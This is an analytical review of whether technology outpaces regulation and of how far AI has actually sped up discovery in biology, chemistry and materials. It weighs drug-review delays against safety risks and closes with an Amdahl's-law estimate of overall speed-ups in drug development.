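Aspray and Doty (2023), in *Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?*, set out twelve arguments for the claim that technology outpaces policy and seven criticisms of it, three of them at length. They write mainly about computing in the United States but think their critique also applies to materials science and genetic engineering. All twelve supporting arguments point to weaknesses in how governments make policy. The case for the pacing problem, as they present it, therefore rests more on faults in institutions, some of which people could fix, than on how fast scientists work.

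Ossification is probably the hardest of these faults to explain away. When a court overturns a rule for lack of evidence, officials have good reason to spend longer on the next one. This slows regulators even when the substance is decades old and everybody agrees which law applies. On the other side, Asilomar seems to be the strongest single case, because the rules came early and still missed what mattered most to many people.

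But lawmakers and judges can help to shape a technology and still act too late to prevent harm. Bennett Moses's own cases include some long delays. California courts were hearing evidence from blood tests in the 1930s, but the state did not let a husband use such tests to overcome the 1872 rule until 1980. Calling the problem obsolescence identifies what was wrong with the rule, but the delay still left families subject to it for about half a century.

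Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut also describe a kind of lag, though they don't use the word. They complain that officials have rarely revisited the decades-old legal choices behind American biotechnology. The National Institutes of Health, for example, can in some circumstances override a company's exclusive rights to a publicly funded invention. As of 2015 it had never done so, even where high prices kept patients from getting treatment. A rule written early can become as hard to change as a factory built early, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to laws as well as to machines.

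How much the delay matters depends on the harm. The couple in *Davis v. Davis* could wait for a court to decide what an embryo was because the embryos were in a freezer, but an organism that was already spreading would continue to spread while a court deliberated. The legal scholars' argument is therefore most convincing for disputes about ownership, fairness and definitions. It is less reassuring about the engineered pathogens that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, though it is still true that regulators who respond quickly to the wrong dangers will not stop those pathogens either.

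### People and organisations as the limit on AI's effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the other argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation called STABL. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how good the models become.

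Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a similar case the year before in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. They argued that in many fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI use lags decades behind invention, largely because organisations need to know that a system is safe before they rely on it.

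"The missing quadrant" uses medicine as its example. Some enthusiasts expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases soon. Sceptics reply that finding drugs is not the hard part, since clinical trials take years. Suppose a country's hospitals can run 100 early trials a year. If AI raises the number of promising drugs from 300 to 3,000, the regulator still gets results from only 100 trials. The drugs tested may be better, but the regulator's workload from those trials hardly changes.

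Kapoor and his co-authors agree with the sceptics about the bottleneck but object to stopping there. They ask whether trials can be faster, what prevents simulation from replacing some testing, and how regulators might work differently. They criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and try to protect them from change. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They value the stability that institutions provide but think institutions need serious reform.

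They place themselves between this defence of the status quo and "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They say determinists often ignore organisations and regulators altogether. This is truer of some AI executives than of MacAskill and Moorhouse, who discuss slow experiments and slow institutions at length.

The two sides agree that institutions change slowly but draw opposite conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that new dangers will overwhelm regulators, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan conclude that slow institutions will make AI's effects arrive more gradually. Which of them is right depends on whether a given product or hazard has to pass through institutions before it affects anyone. A new medicine has to get through hospitals, factories, insurers and a regulator, so slow institutions delay both the drug and any harm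 it might do. They do not delay a pathogen that somebody makes in secret, because it does not pass through them.

They offer some evidence that AI itself still has limits. Models have improved rapidly on tasks where a computer or an expert can easily check the answer, but the authors see a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The authors plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The argument about organisations does not depend on the result, because a hospital might take years to adopt an AI scientist even if it wrote excellent papers.

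### Whom the bottlenecks hold back

Slow adoption restrains people who have something to lose. A drug company waits for trial results because it cannot sell the drug without them, and a chemical manufacturer moves carefully because an accident could ruin it. A careless laboratory or a would-be poisoner doesn't wait for customers, insurers or regulators. They still have to get materials and make an experiment work, but they can ignore most of the steps that slow down lawful products.

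Averages are misleading here too. The economic effects of AI depend on what typical firms do. If nine in ten chemical companies take a decade to trust AI to design new processes, economic growth from AI will be slow. But the risk of an accident may depend mostly on the tenth company, if it started using AI last month and skipped the safety tests.

*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) makes a broader version of this reply. It argues that people find destructive uses of a new technology more easily than constructive ones, because breaking things is physically easier than building them. Each invention therefore brings a "shock", a period in which society does not yet know how to handle the harmful uses. Laws, norms and other institutions end this period, but if inventions arrive faster than institutions can absorb them, the shocks overlap.

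Their premise is plausible for pathogens and poisons, where an attacker needs only one harmful property, while a doctor needs a drug that works, reaches the right tissue and does not hurt the patient. It is less obvious for materials, because a stronger alloy or a better battery has many more ordinary uses than destructive ones, and the ordinary uses may well come first. Two of their leading examples, social media and junk food, did their damage through ordinary companies selling to willing customers, so slower adoption would have delayed the harm.

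"The missing quadrant" also addresses misuse. It predicts that highly capable models will remain widely available, and therefore that society probably cannot rely on making models well-behaved or keeping them out of the wrong hands. It calls for a wide range of defences and describes societal resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it, as the most neglected. For biology, this probably leads to much the same defences as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend.

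Building resilience and reforming agencies are both forms of organisational change, however, and the main claim of this view is that such change is slow. If hospitals and regulators take ten years to make good use of AI, they could take as long to prepare for somebody else's misuse of it. Some defences require less institutional change than others. One agency with a budget can buy and store masks, whereas disinfecting the air in most public buildings would require decisions from thousands of owners.

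## The view that slow review is itself the harm

A shortage of clinical trials may spare regulators a flood of applications, but some writers think the real problem is slow review. An effective medicine, a disease-resistant crop or a less toxic paint solvent helps no one while it awaits approval. On this view, AI makes delay more harmful because it puts more good candidates in the queue.

### Innovation by default

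In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) favors letting anyone try out a new technology without officials' approval, unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. If problems appear later, he expects people to handle them through existing law, social pressure and their own adjustments. The precautionary principle, as he defines it, would instead make inventors wait until they can prove that their invention will do no harm.

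Thierer's main argument concerns opportunity cost, meaning the benefits people give up when they choose something else. Until 1989 the United States prohibited commercial use of the internet. He supposes that the officials meant well but could not picture what businesses would build. People did not miss online shops, because they had never seen one. Similarly, few patients who die while a drug is under review know that the drug exists.

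Most of Thierer's examples come from information technology, but he wants the same freedom for physical products and sees the FDA's order to 23andMe to stop marketing a $99 home genetic test as a threat to that freedom. His rule is harder to apply to medicines. Some new drugs cause serious harm, but usually nobody can make a compelling case against a particular drug until someone has tested it, and a company that needs no approval has less reason to pay for the test.

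In an article for The Bridge (2018), Thierer wrote that supporters of innovation might see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit", because it keeps outdated rules from holding back useful products. He accepted that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight, and favoured informal standards and guidance. One of his examples shows that the benefit is mixed, because the regulator's lag left clinics free to offer stem-cell treatments that put patients at risk. An FDA official had admitted that the agency could not pursue all of the hundreds of "rogue" clinics offering them.

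Dickinson's 2026 law article, *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that rapid change seldom calls for rapid lawmaking. He agrees with Marchant that rulemaking has ossified, but draws the opposite lesson. In his view, a legislature that acts early knows little about the technology, hears mostly from well-organised companies, and produces detailed rules that are hard to change. Dickinson would rely mostly on the general law of negligence, defective products, fraud and contract, which judges can apply to new facts one dispute at a time. Inventors would not need permission, but would have to answer for any harm they caused.

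Dickinson warns against laws aimed at one technology, and his example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers. A 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer on the internet, and some lawyers then read it as covering employees who broke an office policy by checking personal email. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021. The example supports his warning, but it reflects less well on the courts, which took 25 years to settle what the amendment meant.

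Lawsuits also work best when victims can tell what injured them. A patient who has a heart attack usually can't tell whether a new drug caused it, but comparing thousands of patients in a trial may show whether the drug causes heart attacks. If no one is required to run that trial, the evidence for a lawsuit might never exist.

### Review in proportion to risk

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises the US Congress, wants regulators to keep premarket review but do much less of it for familiar products. NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, a set of staff papers from January 2026, argues that new products are emerging faster than the rules can adapt, and blames laws that predate modern biotechnology. Federal policy for forty years has been to regulate these products by their intended use. But according to the papers, many reviews still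 depend on how a developer made the product, and several agencies may review the same one.

The papers compare a virus-resistant papaya with a mosquito engineered to have only non-biting male offspring. Three agencies reviewed the papaya in two years, and it went on to save Hawaiian farms from ringspot virus. The mosquito went from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to FDA and then to EPA, and after 15 years still had no approval. Brazil took nine years to approve it, so the changes of agency probably don't explain the whole American delay. Reviewers have more to examine in an insect that breeds with wild ones than in a fruit tree.

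The proposals differ by type of product:

| Product | Present difficulty | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | FDA re-examines components that it has already assessed in a company's earlier therapies; each hospital in a trial may hold its own ethics review | Carry accepted data over to later therapies; use one ethics board per trial; accept smaller trials for very rare diseases |
| Crops | USDA's review depends on whether a plant contains DNA from a plant pest, or on the tools used to alter it | Exempt or fast-track changes that ordinary breeding could produce; look hardest at novel plants, such as those that make drugs |
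| Farm animals | FDA treats each deliberate genetic change as a new animal drug | Let USDA judge animal health and FDA judge food safety |
| Industrial microbes in closed tanks | EPA reviews microbes under TSCA because they carry DNA from another type of microbe | Regulate strains with a safe record lightly; let one filing cover more strains that are alike |
| Microbes for outdoor use, such as mining | EPA has approved only microbial pesticides for release | Have EPA and USDA divide the work; look hardest at synthetic genomes and mixed communities of microbes |

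Other proposals apply to every type. Agencies would extend earlier decisions to very similar products, use AI to sort applications by risk, hire more experts, and give limited approvals while a company gathers more data. Some of the duplication looks hard to defend. Regulators in 18 countries and the European Union have issued 162 separate approvals for a single bacterial protein that protects crops from insects.

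Much of the evidence in the NSCEB papers is what developers told the staff, and developers have an interest in lighter review. Some of the people the staff consulted also did not know that US law already lets a company begin a first human trial 30 days after notifying FDA unless the agency objects.

Loosening a rule can be as slow as tightening one. USDA adopted a rule in 2020 that cut back its reviews of engineered plants, and a federal court struck it down in 2024, partly because the agency had not properly considered its own rulemaking record.

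### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a harmful product or hold back a safe one. Officials have more reason to fear the first mistake, because its victims can find out what happened to them and complain.

A hypothetical agency receives ten new medicines a year. Nine would each save 300 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 2,000 people before the agency withdrew it. Adding a year to every review would give the agency an even chance of catching the harmful one. The delay would cause 9 × 300 = 2,700 deaths and prevent 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 on average, so it would do more harm than good. If the good medicines barely improved on existing treatments and each saved only 50 lives a year, the delay would cause 450 deaths and still prevent 1,000 on average.

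Suppose AI brings the agency a hundred medicines a year instead of ten, with the same proportion of good and bad ones. The harm from delaying good medicines and the harm prevented by catching bad ones both rise tenfold, so the best length of review stays the same. AI strengthens the case for shorter reviews only if the new candidates are better or safer than the old ones. It strengthens the case for more reviewers either way, because a year in a queue delays good medicines as much as a year of testing does but catches none of the bad ones.

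The same reasoning applies to the standard of proof. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 commentary, cites a calculation that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer is between 23.9% and 27.8%, because these patients lose much more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one. It also cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded in 1973 that a 1962 US law requiring proof of efficacy had greatly slowed the introduction of new drugs without measurably improving safety.

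### What drug delay costs

Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, estimated how many life-years were lost for each year of delay in developing a drug. They studied 27 pairings of a drug with an advanced cancer, in which the drug had lengthened survival in a large trial and won US approval. For each pairing, they multiplied the gain in median survival by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. Erlotinib, for example, added 0.17 years, or about two months, for patients with a type of lung cancer that killed about 1.35 million people a year. By this method, about 230,000 life-years were lost worldwide for each year of delay. Across all 27 pairings, the median loss was 79,920 life-years per year of delay, and the median time from discovery or patent application to approval was 12 years.

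These figures assume that every dying patient would have received the drug. In Ontario, only 24% of patients with metastatic lung cancer of the same type were getting approved, publicly funded drug treatment. The sample also leaves out drugs that failed. Slow reviewers did not cause most of the wait, either. In 18 of the 27 cases, the FDA approved the drug before the main trial's results were published, and Stewart and colleagues attribute most of the time to laboratory work and trials. Regulators still have some influence over that time because they decide which tests a company must run.

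Comparisons between countries come closer to isolating the effect of approval times. Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues (2020), in *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs*, found that 12 cancer drugs were approved an average of 242 days later in Europe than in the United States. *Clinical and economic impact of the availability of innovative therapies*, a study of men with advanced lung cancer, estimated that late approval in five Latin American countries led to the loss of 114,477 years of life. Some of these delays may be due to when companies chose to apply.

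The most useful evidence comes from a change in how fast FDA reviewed drugs. Under laws that took effect in the early 1990s, drug companies pay fees that FDA spends on reviewing their products, and the agency commits to timetables. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and they credit the laws with about two-thirds of the fall.

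Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that this faster access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, converted from economic gains. They estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. They explain that this second figure is deliberately too high, because they assumed that the laws caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. However, it excludes any harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Even so, the gain is large enough to suggest that the FDA had been too slow. But the agency sped up with money for reviewers, which supports better-funded review more than permissionless innovation.

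### Harm found after approval

In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied the opposite error by following 222 new drugs, all approved by the FDA from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety announcements.

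So approval left much unknown, but FDA seldom had to reverse it. A new warning may also make a drug safer by telling doctors which patients should avoid it. The study counted events rather than injuries, so nobody can subtract its results from the life-years in the studies of delay.

According to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, safety events were less common among drugs that FDA had reviewed in under 200 days and more common among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline. Perhaps the quick reviews went to drugs with clear evidence, while rushed officials missed problems in the harder cases. If so, tight deadlines are more dangerous than fast reviews.

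Safety events were also more common after accelerated approval, in which FDA accepts early signs of benefit and the company confirms them later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. FDA took safety action on 36 of them, after a median of 2.2 years, and two left the market for safety reasons.

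Many problems appear too late for any reasonable review to find. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of drug development, cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Only half of the new boxed warnings came in the first seven years. Adding a year before approval would catch few of these harms, while closer monitoring afterwards might catch more.

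### Rare catastrophes

These studies all cover ordinary drugs, and critics of faster review reply that averages from ordinary products leave out the rare one that causes a catastrophe. In the example of the ten medicines, suppose that one new product in 10,000 could start an epidemic that kills ten million people. Ten products a year would then cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year. An extra year of review with an even chance of catching the danger would prevent 5,000 of those deaths, easily enough to justify the delay. But such an epidemic would happen only about once in a thousand years, so a study of past approvals would almost certainly show only the harm from waiting.

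Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses a model to weigh a similar trade-off for science as a whole, comparing the benefits of faster science for health and income with the danger that it helps people engineer deadly viruses. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, he finds faster science worthwhile unless its dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, or roughly 12 million at today's population. The forecasts he uses fall well below that level. They come from a tournament of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting short-term events.

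The answer is less clear when civilisation is at stake. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, anyone who accepts the experts' figures and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' lower estimate.

Supporters of faster review can reasonably answer that most products carry no such risk. A cancer drug or a solvent, for example, can't copy itself and spread from person to person. The people in Clancy's model who turn viruses into weapons would bypass the FDA anyway. An agency could add the extra year only for products that might multiply or spread, and review the rest quickly.

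The NSCEB papers propose something close to this, but it depends on sorting products correctly. Engineered microbes for outdoor use are the difficult case. Developers argue for a separate pathway because EPA assesses these microbes with methods meant for chemicals, although microbes reproduce, evolve and interact with other species. Those differences are also a reason for caution. A microbe may closely resemble an approved strain but behave differently in soil, and an agency that exempted it because of the resemblance might be unable to recall it after release.

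## How much AI has sped up discovery in biology, chemistry and materials

People who want faster review and people who fear unexamined hazards both assume that AI is helping laboratories produce many more new things. That may be true or false depending on whether one counts computer predictions, laboratory results or products. Announcements tend to lead with the number of predictions, which is usually the largest of the three.

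Comparisons of time can also exaggerate how much AI speeds up discovery. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own highest: the superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. An early hint like this would have saved the team years. But it took the team's experiments to show that the hypothesis was right, so the speed-up is much smaller than a comparison of two days with a decade suggests.

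Robin, a similar system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman accepts that both systems took hours to do reading and interpretation that usually takes a team weeks or months, but doubts that science as a whole will speed up soon.

### Biology

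In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out. They used it to improve cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria, keep the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA, an energy source and many other chemicals. GPT-5 chose the mixtures. Robots prepared them, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

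In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe testing 36,000 mixtures in six months, about 29,500 of them in six main rounds. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe at $698 a gram, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Ginkgo now sells an improved mix, according to ManufacturingTomorrow's *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement*. The work therefore went from prediction to product within months, but a laboratory reagent doesn't need the trials that a medicine does.

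People, robots and GPT-5 achieved the 40% improvement together, and it is hard to say how much of it came from the AI. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but by then the staff had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper describing the record it was meant to beat. They had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract themselves. The experiment did not compare GPT-5 with scientists or simpler optimisation programs using the same robots.

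People also did much of the practical work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and reformulated some solutions that the machines could not dispense accurately. GPT-5 made serious design errors in only two of 480 plates. The $422 figure comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes. The same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached it. Another of the best mixtures, tried on twelve other proteins, made enough of six to be visible on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system.

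In the experiment, robots tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 a day, far more than a person could manage. They did this by running hundreds of reactions side by side. No reaction ran any faster, and when the laboratory was busy some waited up to 30 hours instead of 20. GPT-5 had only six chances in those six months to learn from a full round of results. Running experiments side by side helps most when a scientist can split a question into many independent tests, and much less when each test depends on the result of the last.

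AI can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test of two Claude models on designing binders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target. The models ran specialist design programs that were already public, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. The same task has taken experts weeks or months per target. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound, covering 14 of the 15 targets.

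Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10–15%. A laboratory must make eight designs, on average, to get one binder at a success rate of 12.5%, but fewer than four at 27%, the rate for all of Claude's designs together. Since laboratory tests still take weeks, needing fewer designs may matter more than producing them faster.

The comparison is rough, because the typical rate comes from a public database of projects with different targets. A closer comparison is available for one protein, RBX1, where 40% of one model's designs worked, against 3.7% of the entries in an earlier design competition. However, none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was a confirmed binder. Even a strong binder is only a first step towards a medicine.

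### Chemistry and medicines

Anthropic's chemistry test covered the routine job of checking that a chemist has made the right compound and measuring its purity. Claude received a contract laboratory's raw instrument files for one sample and finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for this work, although the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two measurements. The laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because samples wait while chemists do other things. An AI model that is always available could remove most of that wait even if it worked no faster than a chemist.

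The measured speed-up from robotic chemistry depends heavily on what the robot is compared with. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a system that made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a 1.7-fold speed-up. Another ran 688 reactions in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a chemist who needed half a day for each. But that comparison assumes the chemist ran one reaction at a time, while the robot handled 16 samples at once. The gain would be smaller against a well-equipped modern laboratory, which would be a fairer comparison.

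The AI-designed medicine that has gone furthest is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs become scarred and stiff and patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. One of Insilico's AI programs identified the protein TNIK as a promising target, and another designed a molecule to block it. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the time from discovery to a preclinical candidate, a molecule ready for the safety studies that precede human trials, at 18 months, against at least five or six years by older methods, which would be more than three times as fast. In announcing the drug's late-stage trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave an average of 12 to 18 months across its projects, compared with a usual 2.5 to 4 years. The midpoints of those ranges give a speed-up of about 2.6-fold. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes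 from their different baselines.

Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021. A later trial in 71 Chinese patients compared three doses with a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that the investigators called for longer and larger trials.

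In China, Insilico skipped the usual intermediate trial and went straight to Phase 3, the large trials that normally precede approval, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping a trial saves time, but a company could do the same with a drug designed by people. The Phase 3 trial is to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Insilico dosed the first patient on September 9, 2026, more than five and a half years after announcing the drug candidate. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

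Most newer projects have not reached patients. Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergies, used Claude to produce about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* reports that in first experiments, 23 of them did one of the two jobs the treatment requires, and three of those did it better than the standard drug. The company still has to combine both jobs in one molecule. According to Inc. Russia, the founder and only employee of Mithril Medicine used Claude to organise work at 11 outside laboratories, and went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, so the wait for the first patient would be longer than the work so far.

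### Materials

Materials science has the largest sets of predictions and the sharpest disputes about them. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) listed 2.2 million new crystals that appeared stable when compared with those already known. About 381,000 remained after the team also compared the new crystals with one another. A crystal is stable in this sense if, by calculation, it would not lower its energy by breaking down into other compounds. That doesn't mean anyone knows how to make it or what to use it for. Other laboratories had made 736 of the predicted crystals independently of GNoME, which supports the calculations.

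Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence that GNoME's list included compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known crystals, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want to use. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of progress in materials. GNoME could still be useful as a filter, since a chemist looking for a better battery material can search the list for candidates, much as a biologist searches a database of protein structures.

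The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, tried to produce materials that had been predicted. Its robots mixed and heated powders and X-rayed the results, and AI identified what they had made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

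Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerned disorder. When either of two similar metals can occupy certain positions in a crystal, a program may predict a "new" compound in which the metals alternate in a strict pattern, while the robots make a known compound in which the metals are scattered at random. The two can be hard to tell apart with automated X-ray analysis. Leeman and colleagues thought this had probably happened with about two-thirds of the claimed successes. The robots did make solid samples with little human help, so the A-Lab is better evidence of faster laboratory work than of faster discovery.

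In *Beyond Structure*, Lambard (2026) argues that the same difficulty affects the whole field. Researchers had identified more than 50,000 promising crystals in large computer surveys, but fewer than 2% had been made in a laboratory. Nobody has tried to make most of the rest, so this isn't a failure rate, but many would be hard to make. The ingredients may be unavailable, the reaction may require extreme pressure, or a different compound may form first. Programs that score how hard a molecule will be to make agree only weakly with experts' ratings.

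Lambard also thinks that identifying what a synthesis has produced is often the slowest and most manual part of the cycle, and this is the step where the A-Lab had problems. He recommends that AI systems design complete recipes, including the temperatures and the order of the steps, and learn from the results. Existing methods work well for adjusting a known recipe, but methods for inventing one for a new inorganic material are still at an early stage.

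In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) declared that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of a study that had seemed to measure AI's effect on the discovery of useful materials directly. The study, a November 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they received an AI tool. An editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) records MIT's declaration. The 44% figure is therefore not usable evidence, and counts of predicted crystals are a poor substitute for a direct measurement.

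### Estimates for research as a whole

Individual successes don't show how much faster the average project has become. Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate this for biomedical research by dividing a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results. Only one, carrying out the experiment, is physical. They then searched for measured or estimated speed-ups and found 20 in 16 publications.

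The speed-up figures fell into two groups. Some were below threefold, while others were above tenfold for physical work and above fiftyfold for thinking and writing. Hebenstreit and colleagues based the twofold speed-up for 2025 AI in their 36-month example on the lower group. They based the future speed-ups, 25-fold for physical work and 100-fold for thinking and writing, on the higher group.

The projected figures are possible, but they generalise from narrow tasks. One system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in eight minutes, a job that human editors said took 10 to 40 hours. For a whole project to move that fast, AI would have to do equally well at framing the question, spotting a faulty experiment and deciding what to try next. Researchers are also more likely to publish a large speed-up than a disappointing one, so the 20 figures are probably biased upward.

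The team consulted eight experts, each of whom had led a project to publication in a prominent journal. The projects took six years on average, and the experts estimated that thinking and writing filled 73% of that time, which supports the team's assumption of about two-thirds. All seven who answered the question on experimental design thought a hundredfold speed-up was too optimistic, and seven of the eight thought the same about forming hypotheses. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit progress, and six called this limit major or crucial. Later results have weakened some of these doubts. Claude's binders show that AI can already plan some searches better than most specialists. The Ginkgo work, however, gives less reason to expect a 25-fold speed-up in carrying out experiments, since people still had to handle the ingredients and fix the protocols.

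Surveys of working scientists find smaller gains than the laboratory demonstrations. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. Someone who works 45 hours a week could then do the same work in about 38, or roughly 1.2 times as fast. Some scientists may spend the saved hours on better experiments, in which case this figure would understate the benefit.

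Codreanu and colleagues also asked scientists about their backlog of untested hypotheses. About 41% said that it had grown, and about 25% said that it had shrunk. This is consistent with AI helping scientists generate ideas faster than it helps them test those ideas, and the study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions to build scenarios for how much AI could speed up each field. According to a summary by Radar Digital (2026), current technology could roughly double output in computational fields, and the most favourable estimate is a 16-fold increase. The gains in biology and chemistry are lower because of laboratory work. The doubling is larger than the survey's 1.2-fold gain, but the survey measures the hours scientists actually save, while the scenarios estimate what AI could do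 for them.

### Why a faster stage moves the whole less

Suppose that AI speeds up only part of a project. Let p be the share of the original time that this part takes, and let s be the number of times faster it becomes. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. Computer scientists first used it to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. If the part that gets faster originally took half of the total time, even an infinite speedup of that part only doubles the overall speed.

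Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven years to test in people, and AI cuts discovery to a year and a half. Then p is 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42, and s is 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3, so the whole process becomes about 1.4 times as fast. The table compares this with other changes.

| Change | Discovery | Trials | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1 |
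| AI speeds up discovery | 1.5 years | 7 years | 8.5 years | 1.4 times |
| Discovery becomes instant | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 times |
| Trials take half as long | 5 years | 3.5 years | 8.5 years | 1.4 times |
| AI speeds up discovery and trials take half as long | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 5 years | 2.4 times |

Halving the length of trials would save as much time as more than tripling the speed of discovery. Rentosertib's timeline is close to the one in the second row, but with slower trials. If approval comes three to four years after the first Phase 3 patient, the drug will have taken a total of 10 to 11 years. If discovery had taken five years instead of a year and a half, the total would have been about 14 years, so faster discovery made the whole process roughly 1.3 times as fast.

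AI can help shorten the parts of a clinical trial spent finding patients, writing documents and waiting for other people. Inc. Russia reports that Enveda, a drug company working with Anthropic, got a first draft of one regulatory document in four hours instead of about three months. But a trial that treats each patient for 52 weeks still takes at least a year, unless regulators accept a shorter one. Recruiting patients may even become harder. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that as treatments become more personalised, each trial must find its volunteers among a smaller group of people.

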